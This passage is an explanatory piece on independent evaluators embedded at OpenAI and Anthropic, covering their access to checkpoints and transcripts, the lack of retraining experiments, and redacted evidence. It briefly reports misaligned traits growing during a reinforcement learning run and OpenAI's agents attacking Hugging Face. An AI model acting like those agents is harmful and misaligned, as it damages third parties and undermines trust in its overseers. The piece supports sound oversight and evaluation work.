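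METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers misaligned behavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes the terms, which include sampling relevant checkpoints and reading training transcripts from that run. With this access, METR could find that a trait increased during the run. But without comparable records from the previous version, it could not tell whether the new recipe increased the trait more than the old one had.

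Transluce will have six weeks, starting in early December, to review OpenAI's alignment tests. It will be able to read many training and evaluation transcripts, but it says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that this is not comparable to employee-level access. thezvi makes the same criticism of the whole program, noting that the pilots are short and that OpenAI limits whom the assessors can talk to.

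The resources OpenAI lists, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, include checkpoints, source code, training data and discussions with researchers, but not retraining. OpenAI also promises Apollo and Transluce computing power for independent testing, but testing an existing model takes far less of it than training a new one. The assessors could ask OpenAI to run a retraining experiment, but nothing in the published list obliges it to agree.

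After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, METR proposed that independent researchers investigate whether misbehavior can be traced to specific reinforcement learning runs, as The Decoder reported. They would also examine whether the developer's planned remedy would address the cause. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

Even if an evaluator identifies the training stage behind a change, the public may not see the evidence. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't share training information publicly because the information may be commercially sensitive. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A similar report on a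 model's trait might name reinforcement learning as the cause but omit the rewards and checkpoints that supported the finding. Readers would still have to take the conclusion on trust, though from an organization with less reason than the developer to prefer a particular answer.
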